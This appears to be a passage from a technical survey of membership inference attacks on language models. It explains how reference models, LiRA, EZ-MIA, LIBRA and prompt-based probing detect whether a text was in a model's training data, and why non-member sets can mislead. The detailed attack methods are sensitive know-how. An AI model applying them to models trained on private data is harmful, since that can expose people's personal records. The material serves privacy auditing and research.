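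The subtraction works because both losses include the text's difficulty, D, which cancels. The target's loss is D − M, where M is the amount by which training on the text lowered that loss, and is zero for non-members. The reference's loss is D + E, where E is the reference's error in measuring difficulty for this target.

difference = (D − M) − (D + E) = −(M + E)

If E is the same for every text, it changes only the threshold. The test fails when E varies between texts by much more than M. M can be tiny for a text that the target model trained on only once among billions of others.

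### The ideal reference

An ideal reference has the same architecture and training procedure as the target, and its training texts come from the same distribution as the target's but don't include the tested text. E is then only the random variation between training runs. Real references differ from this ideal in their training data, their size or model family, and whether they were trained on the tested text.

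If the reference had never trained on lab notes, it might give both sets of lab notes a loss of 5.5 bits. Lab notes B, a non-member, would then have a difference of −1.2 and look more like training text than forecast A does. A smaller reference model or one from another family can cause the same kind of error, for example by giving rare words a much higher loss than the target does.

A reference model is contaminated if it trained on the tested text. If it had memorised lab notes A as well as the target had, its loss would also be 3.6 and the difference would be zero, so the notes would seem the least likely of the four texts to be in the target's training data. Contamination removes the signal from members in particular, whereas errors from unfamiliar data affect members and non-members alike.

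### References trained on different data

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) measured how the reference model's training data affects the attack. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia passages and held out an equal number of texts from each collection as non-members. Every reference model was also a GPT-2 of that size, so the references differed only in their training. The table gives the AUROC, with the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

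| Reference | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 0.64 (3.5%) | 0.60 (2.1%) | 0.52 (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 0.76 (4.2%) | 0.75 (5.7%) | 0.54 (1.2%) |
| Tuned on other news categories, or tweets about mental health | 0.78 (4.9%) | 0.81 (6.5%) | not tested |
| Tuned on another news collection, or offensive tweets | 0.75 (4.8%) | 0.77 (6.6%) | not tested |
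| Tuned on other texts from the same collection | 0.94 (18.9%) | 0.89 (13.9%) | 0.90 (11.7%) |

On news, tuning the reference model on similar articles was hardly better than not tuning it, even though one of the substitute collections covered much the same subjects as the target's data. Only tuning on texts from the same collection as the target's data made a large difference. The amount of data can't explain this gap, because the news references trained on as many texts as the target did. The tweet results are less clear, because the substitute collections had only 20,000 to 25,000 tweets, while the target trained on 150,000.

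These results may overstate how well all the tuned references work, because Mattern and colleagues kept the version of each that gave the most successful attack, and choosing it requires knowing which texts are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 0.16% of the news members with the best-matched reference, no more than with the untuned GPT-2.

They also stopped training the best-matched reference at different points. The attack worked best when the reference's perplexity on unseen text was about the same as the target's, and got worse quickly as it moved above or below that. Comparing the two perplexities is therefore an easy way to rule out a poor reference, but it can't confirm a good one, because two models can have the same average perplexity and still give individual texts different perplexities.

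### Ready-made references for pretrained models

Most researchers outside large companies can't retrain a large language model to serve as a reference, so they use existing models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried eight reference models in attacks on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. For each domain, they drew 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set. The table averages their results for the 12-billion-parameter target over six domains: Wikipedia, web pages, PubMed Central, arXiv, mathematics problems and Hacker News.

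| Reference | Parameters | Overlap with the Pile | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | | | 0.511 | 0.485–0.527 |
| SILO | 1.4 billion | Some domains | 0.512 | 0.453–0.541 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | Learned from GPT-2 | 0.515 | 0.486–0.538 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Likely | 0.522 | 0.487–0.548 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | Several domains | 0.533 | 0.514–0.555 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | Likely large | 0.536 | 0.502–0.546 |
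| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | All of it | 0.536 | 0.504–0.559 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | All of it | 0.542 | 0.503–0.581 |
| StableLM | 3 billion | Large | 0.559 | 0.512–0.582 |

StableLM was the best reference overall, but no combination of reference and domain reached 0.6. Averaging the scores from all eight references didn't help, perhaps partly because the models use different tokenizers.

It is surprising that StableLM was the best reference model, because its training data included the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that StableLM trained on so much other text that it generalises well and matches the target's loss on non-members, while the large target overfits some members. StableLM probably memorised each text less than the target did, so the subtraction in the formula removes only part of M.

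The Pythia reference fits this explanation. It was trained on the same collection as the targets, and its average AUROC depends heavily on the target's size.

| Target | 160 million | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC with the Pythia-1.4B reference | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.542 |

A reference model larger than the target has probably memorised the members more thoroughly than the target has, so the members look less like training text than the non-members do. The effect is small, with a standard error of about 0.013 for one domain and somewhat less for the average.

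SILO, a more extreme example, was trained for several epochs on a collection that includes Hacker News. With SILO as the reference, AUROC on Hacker News was 0.398 against the smallest of these targets and 0.453 against the largest. Strong memorisation by SILO would explain this. But SILO was also trained on mathematics problems and did about as well as GPT-2 on them, so contamination may not be the full explanation.

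A reference that suits one target may not suit another. With StableLM as the reference, the AUROC on Wikipedia was 0.579 for Pythia-12B. For OLMo, which was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, it was 0.510 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 0.488 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Training the references for the purpose

The weak results on pretrained models could mean that the reference models were poor or that the target models retained little trace of individual texts. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 models and using LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced.

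In LiRA, the attacker trains each reference model on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the references have therefore trained on any given text, and the attacker knows which ones. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on the text is more like the losses of the references that trained on it or of those that didn't. For example, if the first group has an average loss of 3.0, the second averages 3.2, and losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a target loss of 3.02 is about five times as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that didn't. References that trained on the tested text are therefore useful in LiRA, and such contamination does harm only when the attacker doesn't know about it.

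Using more reference models helped, but with diminishing returns. For a target with 140 million parameters, going from one reference to eight raised the AUROC by 13%, going from eight to 64 raised it by another 8%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues therefore used 128 references for targets of other sizes. They trained each target for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently.

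| Target's parameters | AUROC with 128 references |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Even with these near-ideal references, the attack never reaches 0.7, though it clearly beats guessing. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 287 weren't. Someone who accused a developer on this evidence would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, even in the strongest cases.

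Model size has no steady effect in this table, but larger targets were consistently easier to attack when the amount of training data stayed fixed. Repeated training on the same data also made attacks more successful. The AUROC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on a dataset and 0.744 for one trained twice on half of it. The 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten epochs on the full dataset.

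Poor references explain only part of why membership inference fails on pretrained models. LiRA's 0.553 on the billion-parameter target is about the same as StableLM's average of 0.559 on Pythia-12B, although the two studies used different texts and models. If a target has hardly memorised a text, even the best reference can't show that the text was in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute could achieve. That bound is reasonable for attacks that use only a text's total loss, but a method that uses individual token probabilities might do better. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) also disputes the choice of LiRA over RMIA, an attack that compares the tested text with other texts. It points out that the version of RMIA in that comparison departs from the published method. Even so, it says, the gap between the two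 attacks is within the margin of error with many reference models, and RMIA is better with few.

### Fine-tuned targets

Fine-tuning usually uses far less text than pretraining and often repeats it over several epochs, so M is larger. Many companies start from a public model, which is a natural reference because it has the same architecture, tokenizer and general knowledge as the target and differs only by the fine-tuning.

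Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used this checkpoint in an attack called EZ-MIA, which runs the text once through each model. It scores only error positions, where the target's most likely next token isn't the actual one. Training on a text directly raises the probabilities of its tokens, but hardly changes those the model already predicts confidently. A wrong prediction leaves more room for an increase.

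At each error position, the attack subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the actual token from the target model's. It then divides the sum of the increases by the total size of the decreases. If the changes at four error positions are +0.8, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, the score is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5. For a text with changes of +0.5, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, the score is 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, so the first text is more likely to be a member.

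The table compares EZ-MIA with simply subtracting the same reference model's loss. The target was GPT-2, with all parameters fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 texts. The figures are AUROC, with the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

| Training texts | Plain subtraction | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.810 (5.2%) | 0.984 (66.3%) |
| AG News | 0.773 (2.0%) | 0.950 (39.4%) |
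| XSum | 0.961 (14.7%) | 0.993 (82.6%) |

How an attack uses its reference model can matter as much as which one it uses. Both columns use the same reference, and on XSum their AUROCs are close, but EZ-MIA catches more than five times as many members at the low false-positive rate.

Ilić and colleagues also replaced the reference, in a smaller test with GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on XSum and 1,000 texts of each kind.

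| Reference for GPT-2 XL | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 0.895 |
| That checkpoint, tuned on text the target had generated | 0.891 |
| That checkpoint, tuned on WikiText | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2, a much smaller relative | 0.789 |
| A model with random weights | 0.591 |
| The target itself | 0.500 |

Tuning the reference on unrelated text lowered the result by 0.031, while switching to a much smaller model lowered it by 0.106. The reference's data mattered greatly in the GPT-2 experiments of Mattern and colleagues, but the two tests have different starting points, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Ilić and colleagues didn't try a reference trained on other XSum articles, the kind that did so well in the earlier work, so their 0.895 may not be the best result a reference could give.

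Using a different reference model doesn't always reduce performance this much. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, switching to another model with the same tokenizer reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The public checkpoint can also be contaminated. GPT-J trained on the Pile, which contains Wikipedia, so it had probably seen many WikiText passages before fine-tuning. EZ-MIA's AUROC for a fine-tuned GPT-J was 0.781 on WikiText and 0.955 on AG News. Earlier exposure might account for some of that gap, but the datasets differ in other ways and nobody has tested it. This reference can only show whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model trained on it earlier.

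Even with a good reference model, an attack can miss most members if the target was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned on XSum, EZ-MIA identified only 1.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate with LoRA, compared with 82.6% without it. More training data also weakens the attack. On a LoRA-tuned Qwen model, the AUROC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000.

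### Many references from one training run

Comparing a score with a range of reference scores, as LiRA does, also helps with fine-tuned models, but training many reference models takes a lot of compute. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) gets the range from a single training run. Its method, LIBRA, attacks models that answer questions about images such as scanned invoices or medical scans.

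The attacker fine-tunes one reference model with LoRA on data from the same distribution as the target's. After the model converges, the attacker keeps training it and saves the LoRA weights at intervals. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to these saved weights and draws 15 sets from it. Each set, attached to the unchanged public model, serves as one reference. The membership score is how many standard deviations the target's score is above the average of the 15 references' scores. If the references average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a target score of 3.5 gives a membership score of 3.

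With Qwen2-VL as the target, LIBRA and LiRA compared as follows.

| Method | Training runs | References | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 3% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 4 | 4 | 0.794 | 22% |
| LIBRA | 1 | 4 | 0.771 | 27% |
| LIBRA | 1 | 15 | 0.779 | 32% |

LIBRA catches more members at the low false-positive rate, though LiRA has a slightly higher AUROC. The two methods' average reference scores for each document agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93). But LIBRA's references resemble each other more than separately trained ones do, which makes unusual target scores look more significant than they are. At one setting, a threshold meant to flag 3% of non-members flagged 12.7%. Widening the distribution of weights reduced this only to 9%, so it is safer to set LIBRA's threshold using known non-members.

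The attack weakens when the reference and target models are fine-tuned with different methods. A LoRA reference caught 38% of members when the target also used LoRA, 27% when the target used a lighter method called VeRA, and 6% when it used LoRA-XS, which trains only about 10,000 parameters. The 6% figure may be weak evidence of a mismatch effect, since a target with so few trained parameters may memorise less, and Nguyen and colleagues give no result for a LoRA-XS reference.

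LIBRA saves computation but still needs data from the same distribution as the target model's training data. Such data is often harder to get than computation, for instance when the target was trained on a hospital's private records.

### What can a barely trained model calibrate?

For pretrained targets, Tao and Shokri propose a reference that takes very little compute, Pythia-160M after a single training step. They argue that an early snapshot is more useful than a different model trained on a vast collection. The snapshot has certainly memorised almost nothing, so contamination isn't a concern, but it also hasn't learned which texts are difficult.

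A model with so little training should spread its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss per token is nearly the same for a weather forecast as for lab notes. Subtracting a nearly constant loss barely changes the ranking of texts, so the test gives almost the same results as using the target model's loss alone. The published results show this. The table gives the AUROC for attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The StableLM column comes from Duan and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and got almost the same results for plain loss.

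| Domain | Plain loss | Pythia-160M after one step | StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.571 |
| Web pages | 0.513 | 0.512 | 0.564 |
| PubMed Central | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.552 |
| GitHub | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.573 |

StableLM does better on three of the four domains, which contradicts the claim that the early snapshot is more useful. GitHub is the exception, for a reason unrelated to memorisation. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Most code overlaps heavily, so the non-members that remained were probably unusual files. StableLM also has high loss on such files, so subtracting its loss removes the unfair advantage they gave plain loss.

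The main score of Tao and Shokri is more elaborate than subtraction. For each token x, with V tokens in the vocabulary, it is:

score = log [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)] + KL(p_ref‖p_target)

If the reference is exactly uniform, p_ref is 1/V for every token and the formula simplifies to:

score = log p_target(x) − (1/V) × Σ log p_target(t)

This score uses no separate reference model, but it can still be useful. It compares the actual token's log-probability with the average over the whole vocabulary, both computed under the target model.

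Averaged over seven domains, the score caught 2.9% to 3.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% for plain loss. Nearly all of that came from GitHub. On the other six, it caught 0.3% to 1.7%, while guessing would catch 1%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it did worse than plain loss on average.

The same formula works well with trained references and a fine-tuned target. On a model fine-tuned on AG News, its AUROC was 0.836 after one epoch and 0.942 after four. Some of that difference arises because the targets have memorised more, so better references can't explain all of it.

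### Scores without a reference model

Methods that use no reference model still need to estimate how difficult a text is. Zlib uses the text's compressed size and Min-K%++ uses the target model's own predictions, but Min-K% makes no such estimate.

The Neighborhood attack compares a text with altered copies, as DetectGPT does. Mattern and colleagues used BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, to generate up to 100 copies of each text, each with one word replaced. The target model should assign a replacement that fits the sentence about the same probability as the original word, unless it has memorised the original text.

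On their news summaries, this caught 8.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That was nearly twice as many as the untuned GPT-2 reference caught but fewer than half as many as the best-matched one. It did much worse when *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.67 on three datasets, while plain loss reached 0.77 to 0.93. The copies evidently aren't always a good measure of a text's difficulty.

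Lu and colleagues compare the target with itself under a different prompt. They reason that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. When they briefly trained a model further on a mixture of members and non-members, the loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members. An outsider usually can't train the target, so the attack puts a related example in the prompt and measures how much the target's loss on the text falls. If it falls from 2.60 to 2.05, the text is probably new to the model, whereas a fall from 2.00 to 1.95 suggests membership.

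The best version makes the example from the tested text, either by masking some of its words or by having another language model write a variant. The table compares this version with two attacks that use a reference model and with SPV-MIA, which trains a reference model on text the target has generated. The table gives the share of members each attack catches at a 1% false-positive rate, again with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the target.

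| Attack | Medical questions | Medical instructions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context probing, self-made examples | 17% | 33% | 52% |
| Two reference attacks | 1–2% | 8–17% | 35–39% |
| SPV-MIA | 3% | 49% | 60% |

Probing is far ahead on medical questions, but the reference model trained on the target's own output does best on the other two. The method needs no reference model in the usual sense, but it still depends on an outside model when another language model generates the variants.

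Probing with examples from other collections has the same weakness as using a reference model, because it depends on how well the collections match. The improvement from an example in the prompt was moderately correlated (0.55) with the improvement from a real training step when both came from medical conversations, but the correlation fell sharply with unrelated examples.

### Non-members that aren't comparable

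To measure any of these attacks, researchers need texts that they know the target didn't train on. When a company keeps its training data secret, they often use texts written after the model's release, but Duan and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. With StableLM as the reference and Pythia-12B as the target, the AUROC on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796 when the non-members were articles created from August 2023 onwards. The attack was mostly separating old articles from new ones. A threshold that flagged 1% of the new articles flagged 7.5% of the older non-members.

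Synthetic text generated after the target model was trained can't have been in its training data, but membership tests can still mistake it for training data. Most language models give chatbot text a low loss, which the tests treat as a sign of training. Suppose the target's average loss is 2.9 bits on human-written members, 3.0 on human-written non-members and 2.2 on synthetic non-members. A plain loss test would then flag the synthetic text first. Naseh and Mireshghallah found that membership tests did class synthetic text as training data, even when a different model had written it.

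Using synthetic text as non-members can make a membership test look either worse or better than it is. A sound test may have an AUROC far below 0.5, and a researcher might conclude that the target had memorised nothing. But if the researcher trains a classifier on the same scores, it can learn to label high-loss text as members and separate the two sets almost perfectly. The classifier would then be detecting human writing, and would fail on human-written non-members.

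The problem also affects real investigations, such as when a firm suspects that a competitor trained a model on the firm's product manuals. If a chatbot wrote the manuals, their low loss under the competitor's model is weak evidence of this, because the model would probably predict them well even without training on them.

Subtracting a reference model's loss can make membership inference more likely to mistake machine-generated text for training data. If the target is an instruct model and the reference is its base version, the difference is the negative of the implicit reward score, which detects machine text well. An instruct model predicts chatbot prose much better than its base version does, so synthetic text gets a large negative difference, which looks like a sign of membership, whether or not the instruct model trained on it.

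The safest non-members are texts that a developer set aside at random from the same collection as the members. Synthetic texts can work if both members and non-members are synthetic. Nguyen and colleagues generated invoices for one of their experiments so that the two groups looked alike. They could do this because they trained the target model themselves.

A simple check for an existing target is to try to separate members from non-members without using the target. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words in each text, and its AUROC was between 0.485 and 0.536, so their members and non-members had similar vocabularies. A much higher figure would have meant that an attack could succeed without detecting memorisation. A figure near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because machine text can differ from human text in word order and predictability even when the vocabulary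 is the same.
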